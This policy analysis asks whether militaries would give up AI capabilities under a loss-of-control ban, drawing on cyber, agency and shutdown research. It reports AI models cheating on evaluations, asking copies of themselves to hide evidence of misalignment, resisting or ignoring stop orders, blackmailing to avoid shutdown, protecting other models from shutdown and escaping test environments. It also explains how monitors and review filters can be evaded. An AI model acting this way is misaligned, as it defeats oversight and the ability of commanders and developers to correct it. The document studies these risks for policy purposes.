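| Activity | Ban on uncontrolled release | Ban on the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Searching its own networks for flaws | Allowed | Forbidden with any model that could also attack alone |
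| Keeping an attack agent in reserve | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Spying with an agent while people approve the main steps | Allowed | Forbidden with any model that could attack alone |
| Sending an agent into a network where nobody can reach it | Depends on the meaning of "control" | Forbidden |
| Letting an agent spread without limits | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The ban on the capability would remove far more danger, because a system that cannot attack networks is much less able to escape through them. But it would also take away defensive tools, probably including the model the Glasswing partners used to find their 10,000 flaws. Because the capability grew out of better coding and reasoning, developers might also have to hold back ordinary programming models to stay below the limit.

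A country that depends heavily on vulnerable networks might still gain from such a ban if its rivals obeyed it. But R, the value of a rival's restraint, is hard to count on. Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign because the attackers were using its service. If an agency ran its own model on its own machines, outsiders might see only the intrusions, and would struggle to tell whether an AI system or a large team of people had carried them out. The treaty also would not bind criminals.

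In cyber operations, the capabilities that states value militarily are therefore closely tied to loss-of-control risk. Using those capabilities is less closely tied to it, because a state can deny an attack agent any access that its task does not require.

### Whether a runaway agent is any use to its owner

Supporters of a ban can reply that no cyber command wants an agent that spreads beyond its target, because it might alert the enemy, reveal a secret exploit that others could copy, damage an ally's hospitals or spread back to its owner's systems. Commanders would then insist on limits for their own reasons, and a treaty that required those limits would not take away any capability they want.

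The 2025 campaign gives this reply some support. In one intrusion sequence that Anthropic reconstructed, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The operator's work took only 3 or 4% of the total time, so keeping a person at the main decisions barely slowed the attackers. If the AI had worked ten times as fast, the same approvals would have taken a quarter of the total time or more, and the attackers would have been more tempted to skip them.

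The reply is weaker as an argument about safety, because an owner who wants to contain an agent may still fail to. The AI Security Institute had every reason to keep its agents within their task, but the agents still went beyond it. If commanders could be sure of containing their agents, they would give up little by accepting the clause, but it would also be largely unnecessary.

States also tolerate more spillover than the reply assumes. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the American and British governments attributed to Russia's military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including Russian firms such as the oil producer Rosneft. NotPetya was not an AI system, and its makers may have misjudged how far it would spread. But a government willing to run that risk in a conflict would give up a real option by agreeing to a red line with no exceptions.

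## Long-horizon agency and what armed forces mean by control

An AI system with long-horizon agency can pursue a goal through many steps over hours, days or longer without human help, and can change its plan when a step fails. The NotPetya malware also spread without further orders, but it could only repeat what its makers had programmed. Armed forces want long-horizon agency partly because such a system could keep working where its operators cannot contact it. Governments also insist that military AI be controllable, which is compatible with this independence only under some meanings of control.

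### Measuring agency by the length of tasks

The best-known measure comes from METR, which times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives the same tasks to AI agents. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group runs each agent six times per task and fits a logistic curve to the results. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve is:

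P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

- P is the probability that the model completes the task.
- t is the time a human expert needs for it.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon.
- b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Early in 2026, METR's time horizons were about 12 hours at 50% success and 1.5 hours at 80%, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which gives a b of about 0.67. The same curve predicts 20% success on tasks that take an expert 96 hours, and 99% success only on tasks that take less than a minute. The 99% figure is an extrapolation, because METR has not measured reliability that high. But a commander who could not check an agent's work would care more about that figure than about the 50% horizon.

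A 12-hour horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a model can work alone, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. METR also excludes long jobs that divide into short ones, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same reasoning, an undersea drone that patrols one route alone for a month needs little long-horizon agency.

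METR has no reliable figure for the best models of late 2026. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Metavert noted in October that every newer frontier model still lacked a horizon. In June METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depends almost entirely on how METR counts such runs:

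| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these measurements robust. An estimate for December has to come from the trend. Metavert reports that METR's current fit has the horizon doubling about every 129 days since 2023. At that pace, the 12 hours METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in February would grow to about 60 hours by December. The uncertainty in the doubling time alone widens this estimate to between 45 and 90 hours.

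METR's time horizons are good evidence that long-horizon agency is growing quickly, but poor evidence of how long anyone could safely leave a military agent alone. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the times for the rest. Even a precise figure would reveal little about military work, because horizons vary enormously by subject. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put them 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that require using a computer by sight than for software tasks. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while a military staff works from incomplete reports, some of which an enemy has falsified.

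### How long tasks make mistakes worse

People usually supervise an agent by reviewing its work at intervals. Suppose an agent takes one action a minute and adopts a mistaken goal at a random moment. On average it pursues that goal for half an interval before the next review, which is about 30 actions with hourly reviews and about 5,000 with weekly reviews. Later actions also build on earlier ones, so the work becomes harder to undo. A reviewer who faces a week of work is also more likely to look only at the result.

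The mistaken goal can be ordinary. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated to get a high score rather than to solve the task. A supply agent trained to reduce reported shortages might similarly learn to change the reports. A clerk who compared the reports with the shelves that afternoon would notice, but if nobody checked for a month, officers might already have moved units because of stocks that did not exist.

Agents may also hide what they have done. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared these incidents, but warned that a later model with fewer visible faults might simply have learned to evade monitoring.

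OpenAI reports a large improvement since then. It gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. However, OpenAI was testing its own product, and GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks in the AI Security Institute's simulations are contrary evidence. Training can evidently reduce one kind of overreach, but a good score on one test does not rule out others.

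In the formula Risk = C × T × A, long-horizon agency raises C because escaping from an operator takes many coordinated steps. It also raises A when operators supervise more capable agents less closely.

### What armed forces would use it for

Moving a brigade requires thousands of linked decisions about fuel, roads, bridges and timing. If the enemy destroys a bridge, staff officers have to redo much of the plan. An AI agent that could do this within minutes would let a commander act before the enemy adjusted. In logistics, an agent could track the wear on every vehicle and order parts weeks before a breakdown. An intelligence agency could use a separate agent to monitor each of several hundred ships for months, comparing satellite images, radio signals and port records. No agency has enough analysts to do this.

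In these three uses the agent can stay on a computer at headquarters. Officers can read a plan before they issue orders and switch the agent off if it misbehaves, so they give up fairly little by keeping control.

Control is harder to keep when a system must work without communications. An enemy can jam a drone's radio link, seawater blocks most radio signals, and a transmission can reveal the sender's position. A drone that needs its operator's permission for each step cannot continue once the link fails. One that can choose its own steps may still complete the mission, but its operator cannot correct its mistakes while the link is down.

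The Pentagon is reorganising around drones and other uncrewed machines. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, and a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the start of its initial operations. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes the command's mission to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". Larger fleets give the military more reason to make drones independent, since ten thousand drones with one operator each would need ten thousand operators and as many working links. However, a cheap attack drone may have to act alone for only the last few minutes of its flight. The new command is therefore strong evidence that the United States wants machines that depend less on their operators, but weak evidence that it wants them to pursue goals for days.

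### The memorandum of June 2026

Trump set out his policy for military and intelligence AI on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. It replaces a Biden-era memorandum and aims for a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. It gave agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. According to the accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the Pentagon had already announced agreements in May with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks.

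The fact sheet summarises the safety standard as "robust, steerable, controllable". The memorandum defines each word and adds reliability:

- *Reliability* means that a system performs as required under given conditions.
- *Robustness* means that it keeps performing when conditions change, including outside those its designers intended.
- *Steerability* means that people can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues the objectives they set.
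- *Controllability* means that people can monitor what it does, and what results, and take corrective action as needed.

Agencies must also give priority to research on all four. This supports the premise that states do not want AI they cannot control, since the US government is writing controllability into its purchasing policy while speeding up adoption. But the definition does not say how quickly people must be able to correct the system, and it does not mention shutdown. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* goes beyond the text when it reads the standard as requiring a system to be "severable the moment it goes wrong", though that would be a sensible rule.

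The memorandum sets firmer rules on who may interfere with a system. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The fact sheet prohibits doing any of these things "without prior approval". But the memorandum can also be read as forbidding a company to have any off switch, even one it would use only with permission.

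Companies that repeatedly act against the policy can lose their contracts, though agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring singled out this clause as a main point for suppliers in its client alert *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

### The overdue directive on autonomous weapons

The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The existing version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets guidelines meant to make failures in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons less likely and less harmful. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the dangers of a hurried revision. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new rules shortened testing or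 limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

No new version had become publicly known by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 directive appears to remain in force. But the Pentagon could have settled some of the changes privately, and the memorandum also ordered a classified annex.

The existing directive leaves out much of the AI that could escape control. It applies to weapon systems, so it would not ordinarily cover an agent that only plans supply routes. It also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities because the Pentagon thought other policies dealt with them adequately, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

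Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the armed forces field some weapons as semi-autonomous only because policy requires it, although the weapons could operate fully autonomously. A commander keeps control of such a weapon as long as the policy remains in force and people follow it.

### Control by whom

The memorandum's concern about suppliers stemmed from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon earlier in 2026, although the text names no company. Anthropic had refused to lift its bans on the Pentagon using its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Both sides wanted the models to remain under human control but disagreed about whether the developer or the military should decide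 what the models could do. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* lists protection against "overreliance on technology contractors with their own agendas" among the memorandum's safeguards.

Control over a military AI system can therefore mean at least three things:

- *Control by the commander*: the responsible officers can direct the system and correct it.
- *Control by the developer*: the company that built the system can restrict it, change it or switch it off.
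- *Control by people in general*: somebody can still direct, correct or stop the system, whoever that is.

Warnings about loss of control concern control by people in general. A military can take a system away from its developer without any loss of control in this sense, and a commander can lose a system that somebody else could still stop. Four invented systems show how the answers differ:

| System | Can its commander stop it? | Can its developer stop it? | Can anybody stop it? |
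|---|---|---|---|
| Supply planner on a closed military network | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model that a company runs on its own computers for an army | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drone in a jammed area with an hour of battery left | No, unless the link returns | No | Perhaps only by shooting it down |
| Agent that has copied itself to computers nobody has identified | No | No | No |

The supply planner passes the memorandum's test because its commander can monitor and correct it and no company can interfere. It fails a test of developer control, but the US government wants this, and there are good military reasons for it. A company could use a remote off switch to pressure the government during a war, and an enemy who stole access to the switch could disable the system in battle.

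Giving the military a copy of a model that the developer can't shut off also removes one of the parties that might stop a dangerous system. If the developer discovered a serious flaw in all copies of the model, it could cut off its civilian customers within the hour, but the military copy would keep running until the government agreed to act. A commander in the middle of an operation might prefer to keep using it despite the flaw. The loss of safety is small if the government can shut the model down itself and has people who understand it well enough to know when to do so.

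When the United States and China speak of keeping AI under human control, they could mean any of these arrangements. Each government could sign a statement supporting human control while planning to take that control away from everyone but itself.

### The termination principle

The termination principle, the Global Call's sample line against AI that people cannot shut down immediately, requires human control but does not specify who must hold the off switch. The supply planner satisfies it, as would most planning, logistics and intelligence agents that run at headquarters. For these systems, the value a state forgoes (F) is close to zero, because a military that follows its own memorandum would have installed a switch anyway.

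The termination principle, read literally, forbids the jammed drone because nobody can shut it down at once. The drone also fits badly with the memorandum's definition of controllability, because officers cannot monitor a machine that cannot transmit. The Pentagon could answer that its officers exercised control beforehand, by choosing the area, the permitted targets and the time at which the drone switches itself off. Armed forces already accept similar limits on control when they fire artillery shells, which nobody can recall.

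The value of that answer depends on how long the system can operate and how much it can do in that time. A small drone with an hour of battery can make mistakes for at most an hour. An undersea vehicle that can stay out for three months has far more time, and its designers may want it to reconsider its plans during the mission. For a cyber agent that can find new computers to run on, a timer works only if the agent does not remove it.

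The principle would require states to give up almost nothing for AI that stays within reach of its operators. Systems designed to work without communications are harder to cover. If the principle accepted limits set in advance, states would still lose little, but it would permit systems that nobody could stop for months. Requiring immediate shutdown would rule out systems designed to work without communications, which some armed forces would be very reluctant to give up.

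### Whether AI systems obey an order to stop

An off switch is less useful if the system resists it. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a task. This was an early demonstration that models could resist shutdown, though in a setting the researchers had built to test for this.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how often models disobey an order to stop during ordinary software work. They cut off recordings of agents at work partway through, inserted the order and recorded what the model did next. They ran 63,000 tests, covering every combination of seven models, 150 tasks and recorded sessions, six versions of the order and ten positions in each recording. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from their operator.

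Most models stopped nearly every time. The overall rate of disobedience was 0.8% on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions. In smaller experiments, Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check and also hid false stop orders in files the agent had to read. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks.

| Model | Disobeyed an order it could verify | Disobeyed an order it could not verify | Obeyed a false order in a file |
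|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The last column would worry an army as much as the others. If a model obeys any stop order, an enemy could halt it by planting a stop order in a document the army was likely to capture. A military therefore wants an agent that stops only for its own commanders, which requires a way to verify orders. Verification reduced disobedience for nearly every model in these tests, so military and safety interests coincide here.

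It did not remove disobedience entirely. In the developers' sessions, about 61% of the disobedient responses came after the model had confirmed that the order was genuine. The models often explained that the task came first or was nearly finished. When one order warned that the computing budget was almost used up, Kimi K3 took the warning as a reason to hurry and apply its fix. In the programming and command-line tests, most of the disobedient models kept working without openly refusing, so an operator who watched only for refusals would have missed them.

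These percentages do not carry over directly to fielded systems. Biyani and colleagues tested only software work, blocked the commands the models proposed, and did not check whether a model that agreed to stop would have stayed off. They also gave the models no chance to prevent the order from arriving, so a model that talked its operator out of a shutdown would have counted as obedient. Some models may have behaved better because they recognised a test. Other AI models that judged the transcripts could easily identify the programming and command-line tests as tests, but found the developers' sessions about as realistic as genuine use.

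Other experiments suggest that a group of agents may behave differently from one agent. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports on research in which models tried to stop people from shutting down other models. In that research, according to *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026), a fictional company gave seven leading models tasks that would end in another AI's shutdown. This setup can't show how often such behavior would happen in practice, but the result is a reason not to rely on one agent to switch off another, as an army with thousands of agents might be tempted to do.

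The most dependable remedy so far is to take the decision to stop away from the model. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested two small, older models with 20 mid-task stop orders each. GPT-4o mini never stopped, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time. A program outside the model that intercepted its commands stopped the agent whichever model was in use. A military could build the same kind of program into an agent at headquarters and lose almost nothing. On a drone out of contact, the program would have to trigger the stop automatically, using limits that somebody had set before launch.

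## Whether the valued capabilities can be kept without the risk

Those who think states could accept a ban without giving up military value can reply that the link between that value and the risk depends partly on design. Today's AI systems may combine the capabilities armed forces value with the properties that make AI hard to control, but engineers could build systems that separate them. Drafters might then be able to write a ban that removes most of the risk and little of the military value.

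Engineers could reduce each factor in the formula Risk = C × T × A. Leaving out an ingredient that a runaway system would need mainly lowers C, the system's ability to escape. Training away the system's bad tendencies lowers T, the chance that it tries. Requiring people to approve its actions lowers A, the chance that an attempt succeeds.

### Systems that lack one ingredient

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and high intelligence. He would have governments allow systems with one or two of these properties, under regulation, but prevent systems with all three. For example, a program that predicts protein shapes is highly intelligent but not general, and a self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive.

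In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose leaving out agency. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to fit the data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. Bengio also wants to use such a system to check the actions AI agents propose and block any that it estimates are too likely to cause harm.

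Stuart Russell, who founded the Berkeley centre that helped start the Global Call, argues that countries can have AI's economic gains without building AI that nobody can control. Microsoft AI professes a similar view. It describes its goal as "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced systems that mostly specialise in one field and are not highly autonomous.

Russell's claim is plausible for much of the economy, where a safer product can arrive a year late and still sell. But armed forces measure themselves against an enemy, so being a year late could matter much more to them. The cost of leaving out an ingredient also varies widely between military uses:

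| Military use | What the system could lack | What the state would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing satellite images | Autonomy and generality | Almost nothing |
| Planning supply routes | Autonomy | A little speed |
| Flying a drone through jamming | Generality | Little on a short flight, more on a long mission |
| Attacking computer networks | Perhaps generality | Hard to tell, because hacking skill has grown out of general coding and reasoning |
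| Automated AI research | None of the three, if no person is to take part | Most of the speed |

Developers can also hold back one skill while improving the rest. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes Anthropic's launch announcement for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model. Anthropic limited the research skills that "could most directly accelerate AI development". The model improved in general but stayed at about the level of the earlier Opus 5.5 in areas such as speeding up code for AI chips and improving the design of language models.

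This is close to the experiment needed to test whether abilities can develop separately, and the result suggests that to some extent they can. However, the account is Anthropic's own, and Opus 5.5 was already a capable model. The skills Anthropic held back are also among those a state would most want. A government could use the same technique to make a model better at supply planning without making it better at AI research, but it would still give up the value of better AI research.

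Holding back a skill can also damage trust. Breunig describes recent claims that Claude silently sabotages users' machine-learning projects, and traces the suspicion largely to an earlier model, Fable 5. Anthropic had made Fable 5 less effective at AI development without telling users when this was happening, and reversed the decision after criticism. An army would have more reason to object than most customers, since it might discover the weakness only in a war. The June 2026 memorandum already forbids suppliers from degrading military AI without the government's approval.

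### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI that only gives advice will lose out to AI that acts. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who distinguished tools from agents. Both work out the best action, but a tool only displays it, as Google Maps does with routes, while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought developers could keep working out an action separate from carrying it out, even in very capable systems.

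Branwen objects that people slow the system down, as Amdahl's law predicts, so a competitor who removes them can go much faster. People may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

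Branwen also thinks agents should become more intelligent than tools because they can act while they learn, choosing which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to work on a hard problem. Because an agent can decline to act, with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool on every task, and better wherever acting helps.

This last argument does not show how much better agents are. A system that analyzes images may gain almost nothing from being able to act. The advantage is probably large in hacking and AI research, where much of the work is trying something and reacting to the result. Progress in language models has since given Branwen some support, because much of it came from trial-and-error training. But the models learned much of what they know by predicting text, which requires no action, so a system like Bengio's could still be very capable.

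Developers may also be unable to choose how agent-like their systems become. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. Bengio's design might partly avoid this because it would reward accurate explanations rather than success at tasks.

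Even an honest AI that only gives advice might recommend that it be allowed to act on its own. A short post, *Tools want to become agents*, describes asking such an AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources its owner controls. The AI is one of those resources, and perhaps the most powerful, so the best plan may be to let it act. A general who received that advice during a war might well follow it.

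Branwen accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of someone hacking a whole drone fleet could slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. None of this rules out a ban on agents, but the better agents perform, the more value a state forgoes (F) by using tools instead.

### Requiring human approval

A state could keep its agents and have people approve what they do. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 consequential steps in 24 hours, each depending on the one before, and a person needs three minutes to review a step. Review adds 50 hours, so the day's work takes 74 hours and the agent runs at about a third of its former speed. Extra reviewers do not help, because the agent cannot start a step until somebody has approved the previous one. If the steps were independent, seven reviewers working eight hours each could review them all in a day.

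Reviewing a random 2% of the steps takes only an hour, but it leaves a 98% chance that a single harmful step goes unreviewed. Random checks are better at finding repeated harmful behaviour. If the agent took 35 harmful steps a day, reviewers would have about an even chance of seeing at least one. But one step can be enough to give away a password or start an unauthorised copy of the agent.

Reviewers could instead spend the hour on the 20 steps that a filtering program scores as riskiest. The table compares the choices using two invented figures. It assumes that a reviewer recognises 80% of the harmful steps they see and that the filter puts a harmful step among the top 20 nine times out of ten.

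| What people review | Review time | Time to finish 1,000 steps | Chance of stopping one harmful step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 24 hours | 0% |
| A random 2% | 1 hour | 25 hours | 1.6% |
| The riskiest 2% | 1 hour | 25 hours | 72% |
| Everything | 50 hours | 74 hours | 80% |

On these figures, reviewing the riskiest 2% gives nine-tenths of the protection of full review and adds only an hour to the day's work. If real filters were this good, armed forces could require human approval and lose very little time.

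But nobody can guarantee a filter that good. A misaligned agent could split its work into harmless-looking steps, as the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign did. If the filter flagged only one harmful step in five, the chance of stopping it would fall from 72% to 16%.

Filters may also get worse as models improve. Many monitoring methods rely on reading a model's written reasoning, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team is now trying to monitor models' internal activity directly.

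Human reviewers also miss some harmful steps. Someone who reviews a step every three minutes for eight hours makes 160 decisions, nearly all of them approvals, and may stop paying attention. Branwen thinks this kind of pressure was already leading the people who oversee American drones to approve actions without checking them. People who rely on a machine's choices can also lose the skill they need to check them. Full review might therefore cut the agent's speed by two-thirds and still miss many of the harmful steps.

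How much the delay matters depends on the task. Staff officers planning a brigade's move can usually wait three minutes for an approval, but a network defender often can't, because an attacker making three operations a second would complete 540 during one review. Commanders would be tempted to let a defensive agent act first and review its actions later, when some of the damage might be irreversible.

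### Training models to behave

If developers could remove a model's bad tendencies, armed forces could keep both its abilities and its speed. The most encouraging evidence concerns blackmail, which Anthropic studied in 2025. In fictional test scenarios, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

In one version of the test, the model had the goal of serving American interests and learned that its company was about to decommission it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example in which the model reasoned that it could not serve American interests once it was gone, and decided to use an engineer's affair against him. So a system can share its owner's aims and still resist the owner's decision to replace it.

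Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model misbehaved in three sets of fictional dilemmas, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Amounts of training text are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
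| Examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the model also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Examples of advising people who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% or less |

The advice examples are the most impressive because in them a person faces the dilemma and the AI only advises them, so the model had to apply what it had learned to a very different situation, where it had to act itself. Training on dilemmas like those in the test was less useful than the scores suggest, because it did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AI cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents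 also lasted through later trial-and-error training.

Other work suggests that a model can be made to behave better without losing much ability. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced all ten while largely preserving general capability, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each failure already had a public benchmark, so the agents could measure their progress. Nobody has an equally good measure of whether a model would turn against its operators during a war.

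Lindsey, at the same company, is less hopeful in a December update, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

These findings are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over to unfamiliar situations, while Lindsey describes how often training fails to do so. Kutasov and colleagues call the alignment of superintelligent models "still an unsolved problem" and acknowledge that their audits cannot rule out a model choosing to take catastrophic action. They do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

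Poor generalisation would be especially serious for an army, because war differs so much from office work. An enemy will try to confuse the system, communications may fail, and its operators may order it to deceive or attack people. A developer would have to train it to deceive the enemy but never its own commanders, and nobody has shown that this distinction would hold under pressure. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the statement of principles behind much of this training, covers the company's general-access models but does not fully fit some of its specialised ones. Good results on an ordinary Claude model might therefore not apply to one adapted for military use.

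Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how the models were meant to behave, before the usual alignment training. Two models that then received identical alignment training could still adopt different values, depending on the documents they had seen first. A state could therefore shape its models' tendencies by writing its own principles into such documents, but a rival could not infer those tendencies from the final stage of training alone.

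Better training would require states to give up the least military capability, but its success is the hardest to confirm. Until developers can confirm it, a cautious government would still need limits on access or capability, which reduce AI's military value.

### Whether states would pay for control anyway

Some supporters of a ban go further and argue that control is a military asset, because a commander cannot rely on a weapon that might ignore orders or attack friendly forces. If so, states would fund work on control even without a treaty, and they would lose nothing under a treaty that required it. The controllability standard in the June 2026 memorandum is some evidence for this view.

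Nuclear history supports the argument only in part. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could use them without authorisation. But Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later said that Strategic Air Command had set the unlock codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, because it worried more about delays than about unauthorised launches. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the officers who would have had to use the missiles quietly disabled a safeguard that political leaders had introduced.

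A state also has little reason to give up an advantage for a safeguard that mostly protects others. Suppose a safeguard reduces a country's advantage by 5 points and lowers the chance of a disaster by two percentage points. If the disaster would do 200 points of harm to that country and 600 to the rest of the world, the safeguard is worth 4 points to the country and 16 to the world as a whole. The country would reject it, even though the world would be better off with it.

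Microsoft has been unusually open about accepting less capability in exchange for control. In September 2026 it published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes the draft as an attempt to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence. The draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

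Suppose an office agent gets 100 tasks and can finish eight of them only by breaking a rule, which would do harm in three cases and no harm in five. Under Microsoft's draft, the agent fails all eight, so the company loses five harmless pieces of work to prevent three harmful ones. This trade is reasonable when an employee can finish the five by hand the next morning.

So far Microsoft has only promised to accept this tradeoff. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the company was not yet training models on the draft when the draft was published. Microsoft planned to revise it in late 2026 and use the revised version to guide its models from 2027. The draft also forbids models to carry out offensive cyber operations, so a government that wanted AI for its cyber command could not adopt the whole code, though it could still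 adopt the rule about failing tasks.

For an army, that rule could have much worse consequences than a morning's delay. An agent defending a military network might see an intruder moving towards the system that controls fuel deliveries. It could stop the intruder by disconnecting a server, but it might lack permission and be unable to reach the officer who could grant it. Under the rule, the agent would have to let the attack continue. An enemy who learned the rules could choose attacks that the agent had no permission to stop. The state could grant broader permissions in advance, but each one would give the agent more power to do harm if it malfunctioned.

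Whether a country can add safeguards without losing the race also depends on the size of its lead. Suppose safeguards make a two-year AI project take 10% longer, or about two and a half months. A country with a six-month lead would still finish first, but one with a one-month lead would finish second. Governments seldom know exactly how far ahead they are, so even a country with a large lead might act as if it had a small one.

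A state in a close race would probably still accept Microsoft's rule for planning and logistics at headquarters, where a failed task usually means an officer has to step in. It would be much less willing to do so for network defence or for AI research done without people, where stopping to ask could make it lose a battle or its lead, particularly if it thought its rival's systems would carry on.

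## Whether rivals should accept a ban that does cost them something

A government that would never give up automated AI research on its own might do so if its rival did the same. Each would lose something valuable, but both would avoid a race whose winner might lose control of its own AI. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends mainly on how likely a race is to end in loss of control and how far each government can rely on the other to comply.

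### A race between two states

Suppose two rival states can each either race to build a dominant AI system or hold back. A state that races alone loses control of its system with probability p, and both states then lose L. Otherwise it wins and gains W, while its rival loses D. If both race, the chance of losing control is still p, and each state is equally likely to win. The average payoffs are:

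- If neither races, each gets 0.
- A lone racer gets (1 − p)W − pL.
- A state that holds back while its rival races gets −(1 − p)D − pL.
- If both race, each gets (1 − p)(W − D)/2 − pL.

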